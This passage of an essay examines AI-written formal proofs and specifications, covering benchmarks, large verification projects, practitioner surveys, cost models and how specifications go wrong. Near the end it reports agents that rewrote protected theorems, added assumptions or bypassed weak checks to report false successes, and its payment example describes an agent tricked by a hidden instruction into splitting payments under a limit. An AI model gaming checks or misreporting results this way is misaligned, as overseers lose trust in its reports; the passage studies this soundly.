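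AI-generated proofs can also be expensive. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) measured how well language models prove properties of systems written in Rust. In the benchmark's No-Lemma setting, Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $52 per task. One failed attempt cost more than $500, and the model's only explanation was that the solver couldn't connect the facts. After a failure like that, the developer has no proof and still doesn't know whether the property is false.

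The results got much better in 2026. In February, the verification company Theorem announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements in a standard textbook on program verification from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. Theorem put the human effort at about two person-days and estimated that the work would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI, about 350 times as much.

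The ShannonProver study has the best-documented comparison for security software. Ma and colleagues first let strong models write whole proofs, which worked for simple textbook schemes but failed for anything the size of an industry standard. The agents proved the same facts repeatedly or kept trying variations of a step that couldn't work. So the researchers had one agent break the main theorem into lemmas and others try to prove them in parallel. An ordinary program tracked dead ends and started a new agent when one got stuck.

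Given a specification and a main theorem, the system proved the security of MEE-CBC, an encryption scheme, in two hours, compared with a few person-weeks for experts. It took about five hours for ChaCha20-Poly1305, which protects a great deal of internet traffic. Nobody recorded how long the original ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof took, but its size suggests a few person-months. Because published proofs might have been in a model's training data, Ma and colleagues also included case studies from a collection that had never been online.

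Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of a business magazine, reported an even larger saving. It said that a researcher at an American university and her colleagues had built an AI tool that carried out a verification project on the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day, for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months.

The figures are plausible compared with ShannonProver's, but they deserve less weight. Readers can't tell from the article which properties the tool proved, which paper describes the work, or who wrote the specification. The last point could change the comparison a lot, because if the tool started from a specification the three specialists had written, their 15 months included work that the tool never did. The researcher has since joined &Truth, a startup that has raised $70 million to automate verification.

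In mathematics, AI can now write very long proofs when the statement to be proved is settled. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. People had expected the job to take years. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two Lean organisations reviewed the code and said they were confident it was correct.

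These results are evidence only about writing proofs. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, and it does not describe a machine.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The largest result for ordinary software came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

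The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library there has small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library, perhaps as a file to decompress. Claude turned these tests into statements about every string. For each of 239 entry points, meaning the places where a test program feeds bytes to the library, the theorem has roughly this form:

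*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program, running on the modelled machine, exits normally.*

Exiting normally means the program doesn't crash, violate memory safety (for example by writing outside its own block of memory) or fail an internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could test them all.

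Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, typically around 600,000 per proof, and Rocq checked them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, so nobody had to read them. A human team writing 10,000 lines a year would need 18,000 years to write that much, though people would have found much shorter proofs.

The theorem here is about the machine code itself, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it. In the payment example, the company had to assume that the machine code matched the program it had proved correct.

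However, the proofs cover only single-threaded programs with all their library code linked into one file, compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors. Compiling the same library for a phone produces a different binary, which the theorems don't cover. The proof is still good evidence about the source code, but users have to trust the compiler again. Many real applications also run several threads at once, which can cause memory errors that never occur in a single thread. The theorems are also limited to what the test programs can reach, which is about two entry points per library.

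Even so, the project found real bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, because a false statement can't be proved, and the step where the proof fails often shows where the bug is. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another was in libexpat, a widely used program for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

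This result serves as advertising for products that Anthropic and Theorem sell. That matters less than it would for most company research, because anyone with the proof files can check them with Rocq. Outsiders would do better to examine the theorem statements and the model of the machine, which are far shorter than the proofs and whose accuracy Rocq can't judge. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and reuse of old proofs to considerably lower the cost of verifying critical components, which suggests that the cost is still substantial.

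### Work that remains when proofs are free

In all the large successes, the statement to be proved was either easy to obtain or written by an expert. The property "doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every program. In the textbook translation, the original text served as the specification, and Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that generates that specification automatically. A cryptographer wrote the specifications for ShannonProver.

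If writing the specification and the model takes a fraction *s* of a project's total effort, then automating the proof entirely cuts that effort by a factor of at most 1/*s*. When the specification can be generated automatically, *s* is close to zero and a 350-fold reduction is possible. If writing the specification and the model takes a quarter of the effort, the reduction can't exceed fourfold, however good the AI is at proofs.

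The cryptography company Succinct ran into this limit. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* says that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, reviewers may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. They still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

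AI can write specifications too. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, gave an agent the requirements for a program that imitates a simple RISC-V processor with 47 instructions. The agent wrote the specifications, code and proofs, including 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, within 30 minutes and without human help. The program passed 265 tests and did not crash in 12 hours of fuzzing.

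For JALR, an instruction that jumps to a new address and saves the return address in a register, the agent specified the new address and the saved value, and required memory and all other registers to stay the same. Without the last condition, a program that saved the right value but corrupted another register would still have had a valid proof. Such omissions are fairly easy to notice with a processor manual, but most software has no document that precise. The tests could have caught a mistake in the specification, but they also came from a language model.

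In another set of experiments, Anthropic measured how much it helps to tell a model what a program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 old logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 tried to find them by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Some newer models had memorized many of the older bugs in training, but the same model took both tests, so memorization can't easily explain the difference.

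The no-crash theorems wouldn't rule out most bugs of this kind. A decompression program that always returned the wrong file but never crashed would satisfy its theorem.

Optimists reasonably reply that faster proofs make specifications worth writing. When a proof took years, few companies had reason to state precisely what their software should do. Now a team that writes a page of rules might have a proof by evening, and if the proof fails, the team learns something about the rules or the code. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, told Cade Metz of the New York Times that the methods behind the recent mathematical proofs can also verify software. Metz adds that software is much messier than mathematics and that somebody has to write the specification first.

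Deployment would still be a problem if proofs were easy to produce. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells an alternative to proofs, but Amazon's engineers, who don't sell one, also keep testing the code they have verified.

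The evidence from 2026 also settles less of the argument about powerful AI than the amount of it suggests, because none of these projects needed a model of a large neural network, or of the human bodies and minds that Dickson thinks are too complicated to model. The projects do weaken objections based on the work needed to produce proofs, but Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's main objections don't depend on that.

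Most optimists expect AI to help with models and specifications too. Ammann's programme is funding tools that let people and AI write them together and that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. But people can't safely rely on an untrusted AI here as they can for machine-checked proofs, because no program can check whether a specification matches what people meant. Ammann acknowledges that, as proofs scale up, more of the trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

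## The view that only small, stable, critical parts should be verified

Many people who verify software professionally hold neither of these views. They know from experience that verification works, but they think most software doesn't justify the effort. They advise verifying the parts whose failure would do the most damage and whose requirements are clear, and testing everything else. In the payment system, the company would verify the checker and only test the program that formats its monthly spending report.

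The advice to verify only small, stable, critical parts depends on how the effort of a proof compares with its benefits, so someone can follow it without deciding whether anyone will ever model a human body.

### Interviews with thirty practitioners

The most detailed evidence of what practitioners think is *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), an interview study from ETH Zurich. The interviewees prove that programs meet their specifications, using either a proof assistant or a more automatic tool such as Dafny. The researchers approached 56 people, mostly through professional contacts, and some interviewees suggested others. Thirty people from 17 institutions took part, 19 of them in Europe, ten in America and one in Asia. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered a project that had worked, one that had failed, and where verification was most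 and least useful. The researchers excluded one interview because the person had too little experience with the method, so the study's counts are out of 29.

Criticality was the most common reason given for verifying something, and 22 people called it a key criterion. Eight mentioned how widely the code is used. Eleven said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or that it is of little use when they aren't. Four preferred to verify code that doesn't change much. Ten people brought up costs and benefits when asked what holds adoption back, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive".

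Brugger and colleagues identified four factors that help projects succeed: concentrating on the most critical components, beginning verification early, having mature tools, and fitting proof work into the way engineers already build software. Beginning early conflicts with the preference for stable code. A team that starts early can design the program to make the proof easier, but young code changes often, and each change can break the proof. They recommend balancing the two, which leaves each team to work out the timing.

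They also identified five barriers:

- Verification often costs more than it returns.
- Specifications and annotations take a lot of work to write.
- Proofs require expertise and an unfamiliar way of thinking.
- Automation saves effort but leaves users with too little control.
- Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes.

Nineteen people said the work requires a lot of expertise, and 12 described a steep learning curve. Nine said that verifying a program takes a different way of thinking from writing one. Expertise also matters after the proof is finished. Fifteen people had trouble explaining their work to colleagues outside the field, and a manager who can't follow what a theorem assumes has to trust the expert.

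Twelve people raised proof maintenance. Eight complained of unstable proofs, which stop working after a small change that shouldn't matter. One described tweaking a definition and then seeing apparently random proofs fail. Another eight had trouble connecting verified code to unverified code. For example, a search function may be proved correct only for sorted lists, but nothing stops unverified code from passing it an unsorted one.

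The complaints about automation came mainly from users of SMT solvers. Sixteen people worried about speed, and nine called the tools black boxes. When a proof attempt fails, users often can't tell whether the fault lies in the program, the tool or the solver. Ten wanted the tool to produce a counterexample.

Twelve people named the proof as one of the hardest parts. But in some projects the specification was the bottleneck, which surprised the researchers. One interviewee said the difficulty was getting somebody's intent written down in any form, formal or not.

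These counts show how many people raised a point in a loosely structured interview, and more might have agreed if asked. The 17 who didn't mention proof maintenance may have the same trouble with it. Only nine participants worked in industry and 14 were students, though 27 of the 30 interviews covered projects done at or with a company. The answers also depend on participants' memories of their projects. The researchers chose people for their experience with verification, so the sample leaves out engineers who considered it and decided against it.

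Seventeen of the 30 help develop tools they use. This gives them a reason to speak well of verification, so their doubts about its cost are more convincing.

The study's age matters more, because the interviewees had little or no experience with the models of 2026. The eight who mentioned AI mostly spoke of it as something to look forward to. Their remarks about how much work proofs take are probably out of date, but what they said about criticality and clear requirements is much less dated, because those depend on the software and its owner.

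### Larger surveys of the field

Two larger surveys cover formal methods in general, including techniques such as model checking, which explores the states a system can reach. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 researchers and practitioners online. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, which suggests they found the methods useful. But they also found them hard to use, and their main difficulties included scalability, skills and education. According to *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), a paper about engineers at Bosch, Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents were inclined to use the methods if they had enough training and tool support.

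Gleirscher and Marmsoler say their findings agree strongly with those of a 1993 survey. The tools improved a great deal in the 25 years between the two studies, so better tools alone don't seem to remove these difficulties.

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 experts to answer 30 questions for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and 130 responded, including three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Asked whether people can design trustworthy systems without formal methods, about 62% said "probably not" or "definitely not", and 38% said "probably" or "definitely".

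That majority does not necessarily disagree with the advice to prove only a few parts, because the survey defined formal methods broadly enough to include lightweight techniques such as type checking, which most programmers already use. Garavel and colleagues say that success stories for the heavyweight, proof-based methods are isolated. They also noticed that some experts who chose opposite answers seemed to agree, because some had simple systems in mind and others complex ones. A team that proves its most critical component and uses lighter tools elsewhere would satisfy many of the 62%.

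All three studies describe a shortage of skills. Garavel and colleagues add that formal methods courses were shrinking at many universities, probably because people considered them too difficult, and that companies were moving engineers with this expertise to other work, especially AI. Investors have since put large sums into verification companies, including Harmonic, which has raised $295 million according to Inc. Russia. But experts take years to train, and in the meantime, verifying a report formatter takes up time they could spend on a payment checker.

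### What a proof costs and what it saves

The practitioners' advice follows from comparing the expected loss that a proof avoids with the cost of producing and keeping it. Let *L* be the loss from one failure, *p* the yearly probability of that failure after ordinary testing, *r* the share of that probability the proof removes, and *T* the number of years the software stays in use. The proof is worth having if

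*p* · *r* · *L* · *T* > *S* + *P* + *U* · *T*,

where *S* is the cost of the specification, *P* the cost of the proof and *U* the yearly cost of upkeep.

Suppose the company's tested checker still has a 2% chance each year of letting through a fraud that costs €500,000. A proof would remove nine tenths of that risk, leaving the tenth that comes from wrong assumptions, such as that all approval records are genuine. Over five years, the proof would avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × 500,000 × 5 = €45,000. If the specification costs €10,000, the proof €20,000 and upkeep €2,000 a year, the five-year total is €40,000, so the company should go ahead, for an expected gain of €5,000.

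Each of the following cases changes one number and keeps the rest fixed. If a failure costs €5,000, as it might for the report formatter, the proof avoids only €450 of expected loss. If the payment rules change every month and each change costs €2,000 in repairs, five years of upkeep cost €120,000. If the requirements are so vague that the specification misses half of what matters, *r* falls to 0.45 and the saving falls to €22,500. A larger program raises *P*. The rule to verify only small, stable, critical parts with clear requirements therefore favors parts where *P* and *U* are low and *L* and *r* are high.

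Apple's cryptographic library is an almost ideal candidate for verification because it scores well on most of these criteria. A flaw could expose a great many users, and mathematics already defines what the code should compute. Apple verified it successfully, according to Inc. Russia, but the audits take so long that its engineers are conservative about updates.

The formula also explains why six of the ETH interviewees had trouble persuading people outside the field. A company that already tests its software should count only the failures that testing would miss, and few people can say how many there are. Gleirscher and Marmsoler describe the evidence on how well formal methods work as scarce and largely anecdotal, with few comparative studies. Estimates of *p* based on past accidents will also be too low for anything valuable enough to attack, because attackers look for the most profitable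 targets.

The formula can mislead when the stakes are very high, because a catastrophic *L* makes almost any proof seem worthwhile, however unlikely the failure. But the benefit also depends on *r*. If Dickson is right that nobody can model the most serious threats, *r* is close to zero for those threats and the proof has very little benefit.

This advice has a weakness when applied to AI systems. The part that could do the most damage is often the model, which has no clear specification and which its developer may replace every few months. The checker around it is small and stable, so under this advice it is the part to verify. A team that follows the advice may therefore test its most dangerous component but not verify it, and has to hope that whatever the checker doesn't cover matters less.

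### Proving some parts and testing the others

Thirteen of the ETH interviewees recommended combining verification with testing or other methods, or said their projects had done so. Brugger and colleagues suggest using the assumptions of a proof to generate tests for the unverified code, or running a monitor that detects when an assumption fails. In the payment example, a monitor could compare the bank statement with the checker's records and freeze the account if a payment appears that the checker never saw. Some money may already have left, but the company will learn that its first assumption was false.

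Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that verifying only the critical parts gives weaker guarantees, because current techniques generally give strong ones only when a team verifies the whole system.

Will Wilson reports that testing at Antithesis found defects in its expensively verified code, which is a reason to keep testing the critical parts too. His report would be more informative if he had said where the defects were. They might have been in an assumption, in the specification, or in behaviour the specification didn't cover, and we would learn something different about proof from each.

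Wilson also has money at stake. Antithesis runs its customers' software in a simulation, injects faults such as network failures, and exactly replays any run that goes wrong. In a press release, Antithesis (2026) presents this product as the outside check that AI coding agents need. It calls itself a "software verification company", although it sells a kind of testing. Jane Street, a trading firm and Antithesis customer, led a $105 million investment in the company.

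Wilson explained his general approach in *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), an episode of Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads in which the host disclosed the investment. He argued that testers should use as many techniques as possible, because no single one can find every bug, and an extra one rarely does harm and sometimes finds what the others missed. That is good advice about test generators, which take little effort to add. A proof takes more effort, so the calculation above still applies to it.

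Researchers proved years ago that Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several computers in agreement, is correct. Yet *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) reports that Antithesis kept finding bugs in every major implementation it tested. Many of these programs depart from the proof's assumptions, rearrange the algorithm to make it faster, or add features that nobody has proved correct.

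So two of the company's employees set out to verify the designs people actually use, in libraries from etcd and HashiCorp. They had Claude Fable 5.2 read the code and write a model of each library in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. The employees chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties themselves. They then alternated between searching the model's states for violations, running the real library to compare its behaviour with what the model allowed, and trying to prove the model safe. Each of these exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. After repairs, they proved properties such as Election Safety, meaning that the computers never have two leaders in the same term.

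The proofs are about the models, and testing connects the models to the running code, much as it does for AWS's Cedar. The code could still differ from the model in behaviour that no test exercised. The company is describing its own product, but it has published the models and proofs for others to check. The example also supports a mixed approach better than Wilson's remark alone, because the firm sells testing and still uses proofs where they help.

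Testing the remaining parts is much safer with some methods than with others. In Anthropic's experiments with 21 old logic bugs, fuzzing with a language model's help found none when the model had to work out the program's rules, and one when the researchers supplied the relevant rule. Code review, in which the model reads the source, guesses what might be wrong and tests the guess, found 11 without the rule and 20 with it, according to Help Net Security. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 without being told the rule. It may have remembered some of these from training, but it found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall when asked.

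Better testing lowers *p*, which reduces the value of adding a proof. But the same review method also found a new flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could have let it run unverified firmware. Caliptra is the kind of critical part that practitioners would want to prove correct first.

### If proofs become cheap

Optimists reply that the practitioners' cost estimates are out of date. In the payment example, verification costs €40,000 and pays for itself only if a failure would cost more than about €444,000. If AI writes the proof for almost nothing and halves the upkeep, the total drops to €15,000 and the threshold to about €167,000. If AI also drafts the specification, a person reviews it for €1,000, and upkeep becomes free, the threshold falls to about €11,000. Far more of the company's software would then be worth proving, but the report formatter still would not be.

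Some recent projects fit this argument. Anthropic and Theorem's 123 libraries include many that nobody would have paid experts to verify by hand. A Google DeepMind team used AI agents to verify the encryption code in libsignal, the library behind Signal. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean about the compiled program and asked people to review about 1% of the code. Unlike the no-crash proofs, this proof covers a program compiled for Arm processors, the kind in most phones.

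Signal's encryption is widely used, critical and precisely specified, so it would already have been near the top of a practitioner's list of software to verify. Tom's Hardware itself calls proving all the world's software a questionable use of resources. The 123 libraries are stronger evidence that the range of software worth verifying is growing, but the no-crash property needed almost no new specification. Neither project shows that proof has become worthwhile for ordinary business software, where someone must first work out what the program should do.

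The optimists also have a security argument. Anthropic says AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. If so, *p* has risen for all software that attackers can reach, including parts that once seemed unlikely targets. An intruder who breaks into the company's report formatter may also reach the approval records, which would make the loss from that failure much more than €5,000. Practitioners can answer that the company should separate the two programs, which is often cheaper than proving both. But in old systems, people may not know which parts are connected.

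Making proofs easier to produce would reduce the shortage of experts but not end it. Someone would still have to read the specification, and one ETH interviewee found specifications harder to understand than code. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that developers may feel safer than they are when AI also writes the specifications.

For now, practitioners and optimists would start in much the same place. Galois, one of the optimists, sells verification and plans to begin with the critical systems where a proof would bring the most immediate value. It is also working with Math, Inc. on a project to show that AI can help verify real critical infrastructure, funded by a centre at the research organisation RAND. Galois' *High Voltage* predicts that verification will take days of work instead of years, and says the remaining task is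 to prove that this works at scale.

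## Whether specifications can be written correctly

Even if proofs become easy to produce, each one still depends on its specification. A proof tool takes a program and a formula and proves that the program satisfies the formula. It can't check whether the formula expresses what, for example, a company wanted from its payment checker, so a proof can succeed even when the formula is wrong.

Failed proofs are more useful than successful ones for finding errors in a specification. As Donaldson points out, a run that violates the specification indicates a bug in either the system or the specification, and a team that investigates may find that the specification was wrong. But if both are based on the same misunderstanding, the proof succeeds and nobody investigates.

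*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean, and found faults in the formal definitions of 81. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a program for each of these 81 problems and prove it correct, it reported the fault in 44 cases. In 34 others it produced a valid proof that its program met the faulty definition. Claude missed faults more often when they made the specification too weak, completing a proof for 13 of those 17 problems, compared with 21 of the other 64.

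### How a specification can be wrong

The simplest error is to leave out a requirement. For example, a proof that an encryption routine never writes outside its memory still holds if the routine encrypts with the wrong key. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The prover couldn't detect some of the defects, and the remedies were human review of the specifications, tests with known answers, and tests of whether the software worked with other programs.

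A specification can also address the right behaviour but set too weak a condition. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* includes a sorting test that checks only that each item in the result is no greater than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. The test also needs to check that the result contains the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each.

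Partial conditions like this appear in serious projects too. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, verified parts of some cryptographic libraries. One function calculates how far to shrink a problem in each round of a calculation, and an AI prover proved two upper limits on its output. Both limits are necessary, but a function that always returned zero would also satisfy them, even though the calculation would then make no progress. The Lean statement of one limit also applies only when no further input is due to join the calculation, a restriction the English description omits.

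A condition holds vacuously when nothing could violate it. Suppose the company adds a rule that the account must never go below zero, and writes it as *balance − amount ≥ 0*. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 100 − 500 equals 0. The rule then holds for every payment, so even a checker that ignores the balance satisfies it. Sosso and colleagues found mistakes with this kind of arithmetic in four of CLEVER's specifications. In 12 specifications, including one of those four, missing parentheses changed how Lean grouped the formula. This can leave a condition meant for every item in a list with no effect.

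People are more likely to notice the opposite mistake, a specification that no program can meet, because every attempt at a proof fails. An author who means "if the input is valid, the output is correct" can write "the input is valid and the output is correct", which is false whenever the input is invalid. Confusions like this affected 15 of CLEVER's problems.

Sometimes the program meets its specification but an assumption about the world is false. Jackson (2018), in *a new way to think about specifications*, uses the example of an Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to keep reverse thrust disabled in the air. Software can't observe directly whether a plane is airborne, so in Jackson's simplified version the specification refers to pulses from the turning wheels:

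*reverse thrust is disabled if and only if there is no wheel pulse.*

This specification achieves what the designers wanted only if the wheels turn whenever the plane is on the ground. At Warsaw, the wheels at first slid on the wet runway without turning properly, so the software behaved as if the plane were still flying, as its specification required.

Mistranslations from ordinary language can be harder to spot than missing parentheses, because the resulting formula looks sensible. The mistakes in CLEVER include confusing the median of a list with its midrange, the point halfway between the smallest and largest values. For 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2 and the midrange is 5. Ordinary language is also ambiguous. One problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves unclear whether 3-4-2026 qualifies. Mathematicians have the same trouble, and *ProofStudio* (2026) mentions discrepancies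 between the ordinary-language arguments in recent AI-generated mathematics and their formal versions.

### Ten payments of 490 euros

The payment rule looked complete when the company proved it. Let *B* be the set of payments that the bank carries out. The rule is

*for every p in B, amount(p) ≤ 500 or approved(p).*

If someone tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, it can make ten payments of 490 euros within a minute. Each is below the limit, so the checker allows all ten, and 4,900 euros leave the account without anyone's approval. The theorem is still true, but the company specified a limit on single payments when it wanted to limit the total it could lose to a misled agent.

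So it adds a daily limit of 1,000 euros. Let *U*(*d*) be the set of unapproved payments that the bank carries out on day *d*. The new rule is

*for every day d, Σ<sub>p ∈ U(d)</sub> amount(p) ≤ 1,000.*

The checker now keeps a running total and rejects any unapproved payment that would take it above 1,000. The proof is again by induction, since the total starts each day at zero and no payment the checker allows can take it past the limit. Two payments of 490 bring the total to 980. A third would make it 1,470, so the checker rejects it.

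The attack can now take 980 euros a day, which is still 29,400 euros in a 30-day month if nobody notices. The agent can also make two payments just before midnight and two just after, moving 1,960 euros within minutes. If the company's records treat a supplier's refund as a payment with a negative amount, a refund of 10,000 euros allows 20 more payments of 490 euros that day.

The company could fix these problems with better formulas, for example by adding a monthly limit, counting over any 24-hour period and ignoring negative amounts. The specification would still not require the checker to let legitimate payments through, so a checker that refuses every payment would satisfy it.

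The rules also don't restrict who is paid, so a single payment of 490 euros to an invented supplier satisfies both. To exclude such payments, the company would have to define a genuine invoice, and the definition would probably involve purchase orders, delivery notes and what the person who ordered the goods remembers.

### Systems with no specification to formalize

Mike Dodds thinks most software lacks a precise specification. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he distinguishes systems that are merely expensive to verify from systems that nobody knows how to verify at any price. He thinks mathematicians with enough money could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, because others have already verified a compiler. If someone asked them to verify a web browser, they would have to ask what they were supposed to prove. Dodds sees reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent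 specification for a browser, not just that nobody has written one yet.

Dodds calls compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels "naturally formalizable". Fairly simple mathematics describes what they should do, and they have a clear boundary with the rest of the world. Their designers and users agree on the description, which stays much the same as the software changes. These are formal verification's success stories, but Dodds considers them a tiny and very unrepresentative niche.

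For other systems, developers have too many specifications, all of them informal and partial. A client may hand Galois two slides, or 7,000 pages of requirements. Tests, customers' preferences, regulations and the team's unwritten know-how also act as specifications, and they don't all match each other. When Galois finds that a system departs from its documents, the client often answers that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. If Dodds asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, the client may never have thought about it.

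Tests are precise, but not all of them are a good starting point for a formal specification. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a test expresses a requirement only if it changes exactly when the requirements change. If engineers have to rewrite a test after reorganising the code's internals, the test describes the code rather than what people wanted from it.

Dodds's main example is the PDF format, which should be an easy case because it has a well-maintained standard and many working readers. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files. Each does this slightly differently, so the same file can mean different things in different readers. Galois spent several years on the problem in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The company couldn't say whether most PDFs in a large collection were good or bad, and it ended up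 with a formal specification that neither matched existing readers nor described how a correct reader should behave.

Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want". Galois, where he works, sells verification and is otherwise optimistic about AI, so it has little to gain from this argument.

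The PDF case is much stronger evidence against complete specifications than against partial ones. It is possible to prove that a PDF reader never writes outside its own memory without deciding what counts as a PDF. Anthropic's no-crash theorems used partial specifications of this kind, and Dodds himself cites the Rust language, whose compiler rules out memory errors.

Engineers can also specify one small piece of an ordinary program. The paper *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines bugs in real software that developers later fixed. In its case studies, a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the corrected version, while the project's own tests can't. But the fixes were already known, which makes it much easier to choose the right property to specify.

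### How well language models write specifications

Even if a model can't decide what people want, it might be able to turn a clear English description into a correct formula. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested this.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 small programming tasks. In one of them, a function removes the item at position *k* from a list. Positions start at zero, so the right condition on the input is *k < size*. If a model instead writes *k < size − 1*, it excludes the last item, and if it writes *k < size + 1*, it allows a position just past the end.

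VERINA compares each specification with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference accepts output *y* for input *x* when *Q*(*x*, *y*) holds, and the model's version accepts it when *Q′*(*x*, *y*) holds. For every permitted input, two things must then be true:

- *If Q′(x, y), then Q(x, y)*, so the model's version isn't too weak.
- *If Q(x, y), then Q′(x, y)*, so it isn't too strong.

An AI prover first tries to settle these statements. According to Sosso and colleagues, it rarely succeeds, so the verdict usually depends on tests, typically five correct examples and 12 incorrect ones per task. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct specification 52.3% of the time and a correct program 72.6% of the time. Showing models the correct program barely improved their specifications and sometimes made them worse.

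*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems with two parts. In the first, models had to write a specification from an English description, then prove it equivalent to a human-written one that had been hidden while they wrote. In the second, they had to write a program and prove that it met the human-written specification. With ten minutes per problem, the best model completed the first part for 3 of 161 problems, and no model completed both parts for more than one.

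Sosso and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which worked as agents with access to Lean's tools and at least an hour per task. Claude proved its specification equivalent to the human one for 67 problems, counting all its attempts, and up to 59 problems now passed both parts. But the models also repeatedly reported that the human specification was wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed these reports and accepted that 80 of their 161 specifications were arguably wrong. For 13 more problems, the English could reasonably be read in more than one way, and the models had chosen a different reading from the human author's.

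| Benchmark | How a specification was judged | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 2025 | Prover or tests, against a human reference | 52.3% |
| CLEVER, 2025 | Proof of equivalence to a human reference | 3 of 161 |
| CLEVER, 2026 | The same proof | 67 of 161 |
| CLEVER, 2026, only problems with sound references | The same proof | 65 of 80 |
| CLEVER, 2026 | The model's own judgement, with some human inspection | 159 of 161 |

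The most reliable of the 2026 figures is 65 of 80, because Lean checked the equivalence and the audit had found no fault in the human version. The figure of 159 counts specifications that Claude itself considered a fair reading of the English. The researchers looked through its work for evident errors, but nobody proved these readings correct. All the problems are also short exercises adapted from a collection published in 2021, which the models may well have seen in training.

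Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May that its agent Aleph had scored 100% on VERINA. The company didn't report separate scores for specifications, programs and proofs, so the 100% can't be compared with o3's 52.3% on specifications.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses issues from real software instead of exercises. Language models wrote its specifications, assumptions and reference proofs, which were included only after passing a series of checks. Language models also do the auditing and judging, so they may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the material.

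### Easy to prove but too weak

A model that has to deliver a proof could make the proof easier by choosing a weak specification. In the CLEVER audit, where models wrote the specification and the proof as separate tasks, the models did not share a tendency to do this. In the first round of tests, when Claude's specification was a reasonable reading that differed from the human one, it was stronger in 15 cases and weaker in one. Kimi's was also stronger more often than not, while GPT-5.4's was weaker in 12 cases and stronger in 4. The most common fault in Claude's incorrect specifications was a missing condition. A short set of guidelines cut the number of faulty specifications Claude wrote from ten to two.

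More worryingly, when Kimi had to prove theorems that it wasn't allowed to change, in early runs it often added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote the specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues had to add a program that checked the file and restored the original text. *The Prover Is the Judge* similarly found that when the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success.

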